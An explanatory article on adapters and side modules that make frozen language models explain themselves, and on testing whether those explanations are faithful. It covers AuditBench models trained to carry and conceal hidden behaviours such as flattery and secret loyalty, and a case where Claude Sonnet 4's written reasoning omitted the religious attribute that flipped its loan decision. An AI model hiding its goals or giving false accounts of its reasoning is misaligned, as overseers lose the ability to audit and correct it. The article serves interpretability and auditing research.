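# Small adapters that make a frozen language model explain itself, and whether the explanations are faithful

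## How an adapter is attached to a frozen model, and what a faithful explanation is

A large language model is a neural network that uses billions of numerical weights to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nobody can tell from those weights why the model gave one answer and not another, so researchers have looked for ways to make a model explain itself in plain language. One approach keeps the weights of the pretrained model, or backbone, frozen and trains only a small added module, called an adapter, to produce the explanation. Different adapter designs can produce a sentence about what the backbone's internal numbers represent, a score for each input word, an estimate of whether an answer is wrong, or a description of a behavior the backbone learned in training.

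A practical reason to freeze the backbone is that training a model to explain itself can change how the model behaves, so that explanations which were right at the start of training no longer fit at the end (Li, 2026, *Introspective Interpretability*). A frozen backbone's weights cannot change during training, but the adapter's explanations of it can still be false. An adapter trained on good explanations will write ones that look good, and whether these come from the computation they describe is a separate and much harder question.

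### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as one running vector per token position, which they call the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds its result back:

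new stream = old stream + what the layer computed from it

A block contains an attention layer, which carries information from earlier token positions to the current one, and then a layer that processes each position separately. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers wrote. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a module that copies an activation from the middle of the stack gets much of what the backbone has computed by then. But whatever an adapter adds also stays in the stream until it is canceled, so later layers read it and attention spreads it to later tokens.

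### LoRA, and a module that sits in the stream

The most common adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. Each layer contains weight matrices. A frozen matrix W turns an input x into Wx, and LoRA adds a second path beside it:

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands these back to full width. Here r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling constant. Training changes only A and B. Hu and colleagues set B to zero before training, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the backbone.

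For a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, LoRA with rank r trains r(n_in + n_out) numbers, where full retraining would change n_in × n_out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4096 and a rank of 8 as typical sizes. For a square matrix of that width, LoRA trains 8 × 8192 = 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or about 0.4%. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They also found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt the model, so an adapter's small size is no evidence that its influence is small.

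An adapter can also leave the weight matrices alone and act on the stream itself. Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, inserted modules at six layers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Each module reads the stream vector h, normalises it, passes it through two thin matrices and adds the result back:

h ← h + γ(α/r)W↑W↓LN(h)

Here LN is the normalisation, W↓ and W↑ correspond to A and B, and γ is a setting that the user can change after training. With the modules removed, or with their output set to zero, the computation matches the frozen model "bit for bit". This follows from the equation and doesn't need an experiment. After training on a corpus of mostly Python code, perplexity on similar text (a measure of how badly a model predicts, so lower is better) was 5.34 at γ = 0, the same as the backbone's. It fell to 2.01 at γ = 0.5 and 1.71 at γ = 1, but rose to 219 at γ = 3.

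While LoRA's matrices A and B are stored separately from W, anyone can scale or drop the extra term BA, just as with the dial. Ekin and colleagues present the dial as something LoRA lacks, but that is true only once an engineer has merged BA into W to save computing time. Even then, subtracting BA recovers W, up to rounding. For the purposes of explanation the two designs are alike, because either can be switched off to recover the original model.

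### Why frozen weights do not guarantee an undisturbed computation

All of this concerns the model with the adapter off. Turning the adapter on leaves the model's weights unchanged but changes the values computed with them. For example, a correction at the fourth layer changes the fifth layer's input, and therefore its output.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured how large the disturbance can be. Their detectors flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. The simplest is a linear probe. It takes each token's activation h at a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes σ(w·h + b), the estimated probability that the token belongs to a fabricated item, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A stronger detector adds LoRA adapters to the layers below the probe and trains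 them together with it. A further variant adds a training penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate against original model | MMLU score | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
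| LoRA, KL penalty (weight 0.50) | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The win rate comes from GPT-4.1, which compared each model's answers with the original model's. MMLU is a broad test of exam questions, and AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a fabricated item above a genuine one. Without the penalty, the adapter improved detection but lowered the model's MMLU score by seven and a half points. With the penalty, it improved detection by nearly as much and did almost no damage to the model.

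A low KL divergence shows only that two models' outputs are similar. The models might still reach those outputs through different reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe an assumption that would rule this out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They say many tests rely on this assumption, but leave open whether it is valid.

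Obeso and colleagues also give a few examples in which a lightly regularised adapter, trained with its probe at the last layer, changed the behaviour it was meant to detect. When asked who refereed a match, Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name. With the adapter on, it still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm the answer. The paper calls these examples anecdotes. Still, a score from such a detector describes the adapted model and may be a poor guide to what the backbone alone would have done.

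### When the adapter acts

An adapter's output can describe different things depending on when the adapter is active. In a read-only arrangement, the module copies activations out of the frozen model and sends nothing back, so the model behaves as it would without the module. Linear probes work this way, and so do verbalizers, which are separate language models that receive activations and describe them in words. The model may not have used the information that the module picks up, since an activation can hold plenty of information that plays no part in the answer.

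In a second-pass arrangement, the backbone first acts with the adapter off, and someone then switches the adapter on and asks for an explanation. The adapter may be a LoRA, or as little as a single trained vector that lets the backbone describe its own activations. The adapter can't affect the original behaviour, but the explanation comes from the backbone plus an adapter, which is not quite the model that acted. An ordinary LoRA also reprocesses the earlier text with its altered matrices. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a version that avoids this by altering the attention matrices only for tokens that come after the adapter's invocation. For earlier tokens, it reuses the backbone's already computed keys and values, the stored vectors that attention uses to draw on earlier text. The design is meant to save computing time, but it also benefits explanations, because the new tokens attend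 to the backbone's own record of the text rather than one recomputed by a changed model.

In a same-pass arrangement, the adapter changes the stream while the behaviour is taking place, as the LoRA detectors of Obeso and colleagues do, so its output is about the backbone and adapter together. Applying that output to the backbone alone requires showing that the backbone behaves similarly without the adapter, and measuring KL divergence is a first step.

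### Plausible, accurate, grounded and faithful

Even a read-only module, which does not alter the backbone, can produce an explanation that has little to do with it. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that are easily confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces human readers, and faithful if it correctly reflects the model's reasoning process. Two of the criteria in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) help to divide faithfulness further. A model's description of its internal state is accurate if it is true, and grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". This is accurate but not grounded, because the model says it as a result of its training, without inspecting its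 own architecture.

For explanations of behaviour, a report is accurate if it matches what the model does, whatever produced the report. It is grounded if the internal state that causes the behaviour also causes the report. A faithful explanation is both accurate and grounded.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to judge loan applications, and the model refuses one because of the applicant's postcode. The model would have approved the loan if the postcode alone had been different. The applicant also has large debts, but the model would still have refused the loan if the debts had been smaller.

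1. "The loan was refused because the applicant's debts are too high." Any loan officer would accept this. It is plausible and false.
2. "The loan was refused because of the applicant's postcode." The adapter that wrote this writes it about every refusal, because postcode was the most frequent reason in its training data. The explanation is accurate by luck. If the bank retrained the model to go by income, the adapter would go on blaming the postcode.
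3. "The loan was refused because of the applicant's postcode." This adapter drew on the activation through which the postcode brought about the refusal. If a researcher altered that activation so that the postcode no longer counted against the applicant, the refusal and the sentence would both change. The explanation is faithful.

The last two explanations are the same sentence, so telling them apart requires intervening on the model, not just reading the sentence or checking it against the model's decision.

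The example also shows why grounding has to involve the cause of the behaviour. The postcode is part of the application, so the backbone's activations will probably encode it even if the decision depends only on income. A verbalizer that outputs "postcode" from those activations is responding to a real internal state, but it does not explain the decision, because that state did not cause it.

Real models do give plausible but false explanations. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models act as loan officers and compared their decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation was added. Its written reasoning never cited religion. Both times it cited the same debt-to-income ratio, once as a decisive concern and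 once as a concern outweighed by good credit. This one flip could be chance, since the model answered each version only once. But over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

### Why imitation can stop short of faithfulness

The usual way to train an explaining adapter is to show it example explanations and adjust its weights until it assigns high probability to their words. This objective scores only the words, not how the adapter produced them. If people wrote the examples by judging what would be a sensible reason, the adapter learns to give sensible reasons, and in the loan case it will cite the debts. Jacovi and Goldberg say that plausibility dominates in text generators trained on written explanations, and that nothing guarantees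 faithfulness. People can't write better examples just by trying harder, because they don't know how the model reached its answer, which is why they need the explanation.

Training on true examples removes the falsehoods, but an adapter's explanations can still be correct by luck. Li notes that trivial rules of thumb can produce many correct explanations. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" affect the model's next word more than "the" does, and an adapter can learn to make the same guess without using the backbone.

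A frozen backbone makes the problem worse in one respect. Because its weights are fixed, the activations depend only on the text, and so does the correct explanation. An adapter with access to the text could in principle learn to predict the explanation from the text alone, ignore the activations, and still score well on new texts. A small adapter may lack the capacity to do this when the backbone's reasons are complicated or odd, but a high score alone doesn't show whether the adapter used the activations. A better test is to give the same text to several models that behave differently for known reasons, because the correct explanation then depends on the model as well as the text.

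An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who trusted the answers with highlighted content words would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and which inputs. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the current tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, with conclusions that can change from one task or model to another.

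### Where the training labels come from

If human judgement cannot provide true explanations, something else has to. One of the two usual sources is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. It learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and most of the weights f are zero for any given token. Each direction is an SAE feature. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages in which its weight is high and describes what they have in common, such as "postal addresses". The direction and its label then form a training pair, with the direction as the input and the label as the target output.

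Such labels are easy to produce, and they describe real directions in the backbone's activation space. But a label summarises the texts in which a feature appears, not what the backbone then does with the feature. Li also observes that methods meant to isolate one concept per feature often find features that stand for several. An adapter can therefore reproduce its labels perfectly, including their mistakes.

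The other source is the implanted behaviour, a habit that researchers train into a model so that they know what a correct report would be. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked directly. The researchers had another language model remove the revealing parts from these answers, then trained on the edited versions, after which the models revealed the behaviour far less often. They then tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring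 out the behaviour, and every model showed it more strongly than the original Llama did.

When models have different implanted behaviours, the same question has a different right answer for each model, which is not possible with a single frozen backbone. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their adapter on hundreds of models outside AuditBench, each with implanted behaviours, and used AuditBench as a test. In this kind of work, the backbone includes the implanted behaviour and stays frozen while the explaining adapter is trained.

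Researchers can check whether a report is accurate by implanting a behaviour in the model. This does not show which internal state produces the behaviour, so grounding must be tested separately. An adapter trained on many implanted behaviours can also guess a likely one. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter tended to report behaviours from its training even when applied to models that lacked them.

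## Side modules that show intermediate predictions or score input words

The tuned lens and AutoGnothi are read-only modules, unlike adapters that feed an activation back into the model and have the model describe it. The tuned lens shows, at each layer, which next word the model seems likely to predict. AutoGnothi, which is later and larger, scores each input word by its contribution to the prediction.

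### The tuned lens

A language model turns its last activation into next-token scores by normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U. In 2020 a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist applied the same two operations to activations from earlier layers. This is the logit lens:

LogitLens(h) = LN(h)W_U

It amounts to deleting every layer after h. The method worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it failed on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens had a systematic bias of four to five bits towards some tokens over others in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068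 bits on the same measure.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for this. Later layers may add something that isn't zero on average, so deleting them removes a constant that the model relies on. Layers also differ in how they represent the same feature. The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, trained separately for each layer ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓh + b_ℓ)

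Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and those from the frozen model's last layer. Training a full set of maps took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and finished in less than an hour on eight GPUs. According to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), other researchers have since trained low-rank lenses on models with up to 32 billion weights.

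A lens could make good predictions from features that the model does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in activation space whose erasure changed the lens's output most, then repeatedly for the most influential direction at right angles to those already found. They erased each direction from the model's own activations, by setting the component along it to its average value, and measured how much the model's final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model.

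A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the activation's values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text, then compared how the lens's and the model's probabilities changed. The changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. So the lens's output depends on parts of the activation that the model also uses, which can't be shown for most probes.

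### How a lens can run ahead of the model

The lens can pass both tests and still misrepresent what the model has computed by a given layer. Take the prompt "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the". Suppose the activation at layer 10 encodes "currency" and "Eiffel Tower", and the model retrieves "France" at layer 15 and "euro" at layer 20. Because the lens at layer 10 is trained to match the final output, its matrix can turn "currency" into support for every currency, and "Eiffel Tower" into support for French and European words. "Euro" gets both kinds of support, so the lens ranks it first before the model has retrieved either "France" or "euro". Erasing "Eiffel Tower" at layer 10 would make "euro" less likely in both the lens and the model, as the causal tests require.

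Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this pattern on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. The tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output, and the researchers found it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting internal computation. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained matrix with a measurement of how a small change to an activation affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

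Belrose and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained the lens on the model's own output rather than on correct answers, so that training would not reward it for learning anything the model had not. This keeps out knowledge the model lacks, but the lens could still skip ahead to what the model works out a few layers later. Their prompts with wrongly labelled examples provide better evidence. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the lens's predictions peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance at the last one. If the lens always skipped to the final answer, its accuracy would have been at chance in the early layers too.

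Even a lens that shows the right intermediate step may show it at a token where the model doesn't use it. *MicroLens* (2026) examines two-hop questions, where the model must first recall an entity, such as France in the example above. The entity was readable at two tokens, but editing the activations showed that the model used it at only one.

### Shapley values

AutoGnothi estimates how much each input word contributed to a prediction. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a reward fairly among players. Here the players are words and the reward is the model's output, such as the probability that a review is positive. If the words are revealed one at a time, a word's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that word appears, averaged over all possible orders.

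For an input of d words, let v(S) be the output when only the words in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of word i is then

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of words in it.

Suppose a classifier gives the following probabilities that "not very good" is a positive review. The numbers are invented.

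| Visible words | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.40 |
| very | 0.50 |
| good | 0.80 |
| not, very | 0.40 |
| not, good | 0.20 |
| very, good | 0.90 |
| not, very, good | 0.30 |

Three words have six possible orders. "Not" comes first in two of them and last in two. It comes second after "very" in one, and second after "good" in one. The weights are therefore 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6:

φ(not) = ⅓(0.40 − 0.50) + ⅙(0.40 − 0.50) + ⅙(0.20 − 0.80) + ⅓(0.30 − 0.90) = −0.35

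φ(very) = ⅓(0.50 − 0.50) + ⅙(0.40 − 0.40) + ⅙(0.90 − 0.80) + ⅓(0.30 − 0.20) = +0.05

φ(good) = ⅓(0.80 − 0.50) + ⅙(0.20 − 0.40) + ⅙(0.90 − 0.50) + ⅓(0.30 − 0.40) = +0.10

The three values add up to −0.20, which is the output for the whole phrase (0.30) minus the output for no words (0.50). Shapley values always add up to this difference, a property called efficiency. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) notes that they are the only scores that combine efficiency with symmetry (words with identical effects get equal scores), the dummy axiom (a word that never changes the output gets zero) and linearity (if one output is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs).

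The average hides a good deal. "Good" scores +0.10, although adding it to "not very" lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.30.

Scoring three words exactly takes eight runs of the model, one for each subset of the words, and scoring a hundred would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. KernelSHAP, a standard shortcut, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits the scores by regression, but it must repeat this for every new text. Another option is to train a second network to output the scores directly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes one for text classifiers that reached high accuracy with as few as 5,000 training texts. However, it is a separate model and needs a new training set for each classifier it explains.

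### How AutoGnothi works

*Gnothi Seauton* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attaches the second network to the model it explains. Most of the paper's experiments were on image classifiers. The language experiments used BERT-base, a transformer with 109 million weights, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

AutoGnothi's side network has as many attention blocks as BERT, but each is a quarter as wide. At every depth, a small trained layer compresses BERT's activation and passes it to the matching side block. A few layers at the end produce one score per token. The side network feeds nothing into BERT, so the error signal doesn't have to pass back through BERT, and training needs less memory than usual.

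Training has three stages, and only the side network's weights change. It first learns to classify reviews from the correct labels. In the second stage it becomes a surrogate for BERT. Computing Shapley values requires outputs for incomplete texts, which an ordinary classifier handles unreliably, so the surrogate g sees a random part of a review, x_S, and learns to match BERT's output f for the whole review x:

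L_surrogate = E[KL(f(x) ‖ g(x_S))]

In the last stage, a new output head replaces the classification head, and the network learns scores φ that predict the surrogate's outputs:

L_explainer = E[(g(x_S) − g(x_∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ)²]

Here x_∅ is the review with every word hidden. For any set of visible words, the scores should add up to the change in output they produce. With "not" and "good" visible in the example above, the change is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, while their Shapley values add up to −0.35 + 0.10 = −0.25. No three scores fit all the subsets, but the exact Shapley values give the smallest average error, provided that training samples subsets with the right weights and the scores add up to the total change. AutoGnothi enforces the second condition by adding the same correction to every score. Training therefore never requires computing a true Shapley value. The Yelp dataset has 560,000 training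 reviews, and each training pass drew 2,048 of them.

Wang and colleagues, like Li, warn that retraining a model to explain itself may change the model being explained. They also tested other designs on an image classifier. Training the whole model to predict and explain at once lowered accuracy by 4.0% and gave worse explanations than AutoGnothi. Freezing the model and training only a new output head left accuracy intact, but the explanations were about as bad as those from training the whole model. They blame conflicting training signals for the first result and too few trainable weights for the second.

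### Cost and scores on Yelp

Wang and colleagues compared AutoGnothi with a text version of an explainer by Covert and colleagues, which uses the same training objectives but is a separate, full-sized network. They scored the explanations by insertion and deletion. Insertion reveals the words of a review from the highest score to the lowest and averages the predicted probability as they appear, so a higher result is better. Deletion removes the words in the same order, so a lower result is better.

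| BERT-base on Yelp | Separate explainer | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained for the explainer | 127.8 million | 17.2 million |
| Memory for training it | 1,956 MB | 685 MB |
| Operations per prediction with explanation | 213.5 billion | 116.7 billion |
| Time per prediction with explanation | 167 ms | 119 ms |
| Insertion | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| Deletion | 0.173 | 0.100 |

KernelSHAP did much worse, at 0.889 and 0.462. The savings are large, but the side network has 16% as many weights as BERT, far more than a typical LoRA. The language results also come from only one small classifier, one dataset and two competing methods.

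### Which model the scores describe

Wang and colleagues call the explanations faithful and "theoretically guaranteed", but the training targets come from the surrogate, not from BERT. The best possible surrogate outputs the average of BERT's predictions over all reviews that share the visible words. Suppose BERT's prediction depends on "terrible" and not on "refund", but most reviews that mention a refund also contain "terrible". Given only "refund", the surrogate will predict a negative review, so "refund" gets part of the credit for a prediction it did not affect. The scores then satisfy the dummy axiom for the surrogate but not for BERT.

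Neither of the paper's two theorems closes this gap. According to one, the difference between the surrogate's and BERT's predictions shrinks towards zero with training, but the proof drops a term, the lowest loss that any surrogate can reach. That loss is not zero, because the word "very" alone does not determine what BERT would predict for the full review. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the network's weights, which is not true of neural networks in general. The other theorem limits how far the scores can be from the surrogate's exact Shapley values, not BERT's.

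The surrogate's accuracy is another reason to doubt that it closely copies BERT. BERT classified 90.1% of complete reviews correctly, while AutoGnothi's surrogate classified 92.8% correctly with some of the words hidden. A close copy would not normally outperform the original with less of the text. The first stage of training, which used correct labels, is a likely source of the extra accuracy, and the explainer starts from the surrogate's weights. Some of AutoGnothi's output may therefore reflect what the side network learned about reviews rather than what BERT does with them. Belrose and colleagues avoided this risk by training their lens without the correct labels.

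The insertion and deletion scores can't answer this question, because Wang and colleagues also computed them with the surrogate. When they shrank the side network from an eighth to a thirty-second of the backbone's width, the deletion score on images improved from 0.80 to 0.55 (lower is better), even though insertion got worse and they judged the narrower network too small to learn good explanations. If they scored each explainer with its own surrogate, the weaker surrogate's confidence may have dropped quickly whichever parts of the image were removed.

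Wang and colleagues report that the explainer's internal features resemble the backbone's more closely than those of other explainers do, and they offer this as evidence of a real link between prediction and explanation. Some resemblance is expected, though, because the side network takes the backbone's activations as input. A stronger test would be to alter BERT so that it ignores a certain word, leave the side network unchanged, and see whether the word's score falls to zero.

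Even BERT's exact Shapley values would describe only how its output depends on its input. Any two classifiers that produce the eight probabilities in the table above have the same Shapley values. One might detect "good" at an early layer and reverse its meaning on finding "not", while another might look up all eight combinations in a stored table. Such scores can therefore be accurate about behaviour without identifying the internal state that caused it.

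Chatbots raise a further problem because they usually pick their words partly at random. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the Shapley guarantees assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Whether the guarantees still hold under random sampling depends on the implementation. BERT avoids this problem because it outputs the same probability each time it is given the same input.

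### Wrapper Boxes and faithfulness by construction

With both the tuned lens and AutoGnothi, one system makes the prediction and another explains it. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) used the explainer itself to make the predictions. They fine-tuned a language model as usual, ran all its training texts through it, and stored the activations from the layer just before the output head. They then replaced the head with a simple, transparent classifier that made predictions from these activations.

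One such classifier is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k stored texts whose activations are closest to the new text's and takes a majority vote of their labels. The others are a decision tree, which sorts a text into a group by a series of threshold rules, and a method that assigns the text to the nearest of two or three clusters. In each case the explanation is the set of training texts whose labels decided the outcome. If the user sees all of them, the explanation is faithful by construction, because the classifier made its decision by a vote among those texts. Showing only a few is easier for the user but less faithful.

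The loss in accuracy was small, at most 2.8 points across three wrapped models. DeBERTa-large, one of these models, detected toxic statements with 82.8% accuracy, and nearest neighbours on its activations scored one point higher. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, nearest neighbours scored 0.8 points lower than DeBERTa's 91.8%.

Su and colleagues state that the explanations are faithful to the wrapper and not to the original model, whose head may predict a different label. They also built wrappers on activations from Llama, Mistral and Gemma models that had not been trained on the task, and these wrappers were far more accurate than the models' own answers. The wrappers and the models must often have disagreed, and a list of neighbours that led the wrapper to the right label can't explain why Llama gave the wrong one. An organisation that wants these explanations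 also has to use the wrapper's predictions in place of the model's.

The researchers also tested the explanations by intervention, looking for a set of training texts whose removal would reverse a given decision. With nearest neighbours, they found one every time. The typical set had 211 texts for toxicity and about 78 for the sentence task. However, they left the stored activations unchanged, and these came from a model trained partly on the removed texts. Retraining that model as well might have led to a different decision.

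The explanation also does not show why the model gives two statements similar activations. If DeBERTa places two statements close together because both mention the same ethnic group, the nearest-neighbour explanation will correctly identify one as the reason for calling the other toxic, but the user will not learn that the shared mention brought them together.

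## Adapters that judge the model's own answer

Some adapters assess whether the backbone's answer is right, while the tuned lens and AutoGnothi describe only how a prediction came about. Gnosis, a small network attached to a frozen model, estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The hallucination probes of Obeso and colleagues score each token as the model writes. Split Personality Training uses a LoRA adapter to write a review of the answer that ends in PASS or FAIL.

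### How Gnosis works

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a read-only module with about 5 million weights. Its inputs are the last layer's activation at every token of the question and answer, and the backbone's attention maps, which are tables of how much each token drew on every earlier one.

Both inputs grow with the length of the text, so Gnosis first shrinks the activations to 192 positions and each map to a 256 × 256 grid. One encoder turns the shrunken activations into a single vector, z_hid. Another summarises each map with learned image filters and fixed statistics, such as how widely attention spreads and how much of it stays on nearby tokens, and combines the summaries into a vector z_attn. A small network g then produces the probability that the answer is correct:

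p = σ(g(z_hid, z_attn))

Training minimises −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To get the labels, Ghasemabadi and Niu ran each backbone on about 14,000 competition maths problems, twice each, and on 40,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA. They compared each final answer with the known one and discarded outputs without a valid answer. For the largest backbone, with 20 billion weights, generating the data and training the module took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost about $25.

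The table gives AUC for answers by Qwen3 1.7B. MMLU-Pro is a set of academic exam questions that Gnosis did not train on.

| Detector | Maths | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork, a separate 8-billion-weight judge | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

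Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that judged the answers from their text, beat Gnosis on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.90. It also scored higher on the 20-billion-weight backbone's maths answers, with 0.92 to Gnosis's 0.85.

A Gnosis head trained on the 1.7B model also judged answers written by the 4B model in the same family. It scored 0.93 on maths, 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro, while a head trained on the 4B model itself scored 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that errors have a similar internal structure in models of different sizes. But the two models' activations have different widths, so the transferred head presumably reads the small model's activations as it processes the larger model's text. If so, its score can't depend on what happened inside the larger model, and most of the information the head needs is available without access to the model that wrote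 the answer.

Gnosis was also nearly as accurate after seeing 40% of an answer as after seeing all of it. A system could therefore save computing time by stopping a failing answer early. However, the decisive mistake in some of these answers may come after the 40% point, so the score may reflect how hard the question is rather than any mistake in the answer.

### Flagging invented details in long answers

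A long answer can mix true and invented details, so a single label for the whole answer can't show which details are invented. Obeso and colleagues had models write detailed answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked the names, dates, citations and similar items in each answer and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

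In a marked span such as "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The training loss therefore combines a term for individual tokens with a term for the highest-scoring token in each span s:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_{i∈s} pᵢ)

BCE is the same loss Gnosis uses, except that here y = 1 means invented. The weight wᵢ is 10 inside marked spans and 1 elsewhere, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the probe needs to give a high score to only one token in an invented item, but a low score to every token in a genuine one.

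On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.867 and the LoRA probe 0.905. The best output-based method, semantic entropy, reached 0.714. It samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. On short quiz answers the probes' advantage was less consistent, and for Llama-3.1-8B token entropy (0.938) beat the linear probe (0.918).

Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers trailed them by about 0.10 on long ones. When a LoRA probe judged text written by a different model, its AUC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Obeso and colleagues infer that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that are not specific to one model. This is convenient for monitoring, but it makes a high score weak evidence about the particular model that made the error.

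The KL penalty largely prevents a LoRA probe from changing what the model writes, but most of the paper's LoRA results come from adapters that instead use a weak penalty on next-word prediction errors. With such an adapter switched on, Llama-3.1-8B won only 34.4% of comparisons with the original model. Strengthening this penalty raised the win rate to 47.2% but slightly increased the KL divergence, from 0.050 to 0.061. The original models wrote the text used in the detection tests, so the damage matters only if the adapter stays on while the model writes.

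### How many flags are right

At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine items, the LoRA probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 72.3% of the invented ones. Suppose the model makes 1,000 claims, each containing one checkable detail, and 200 are wrong. The probe flags about 145 of the wrong claims and 80 of the 800 right ones. About 64% of its 225 flags are correct, and it misses 55 errors. The result depends heavily on how often the model is wrong:

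| Wrong claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 95 | 28% |
| 200 | 145 | 80 | 64% |
| 500 | 361 | 50 | 88% |

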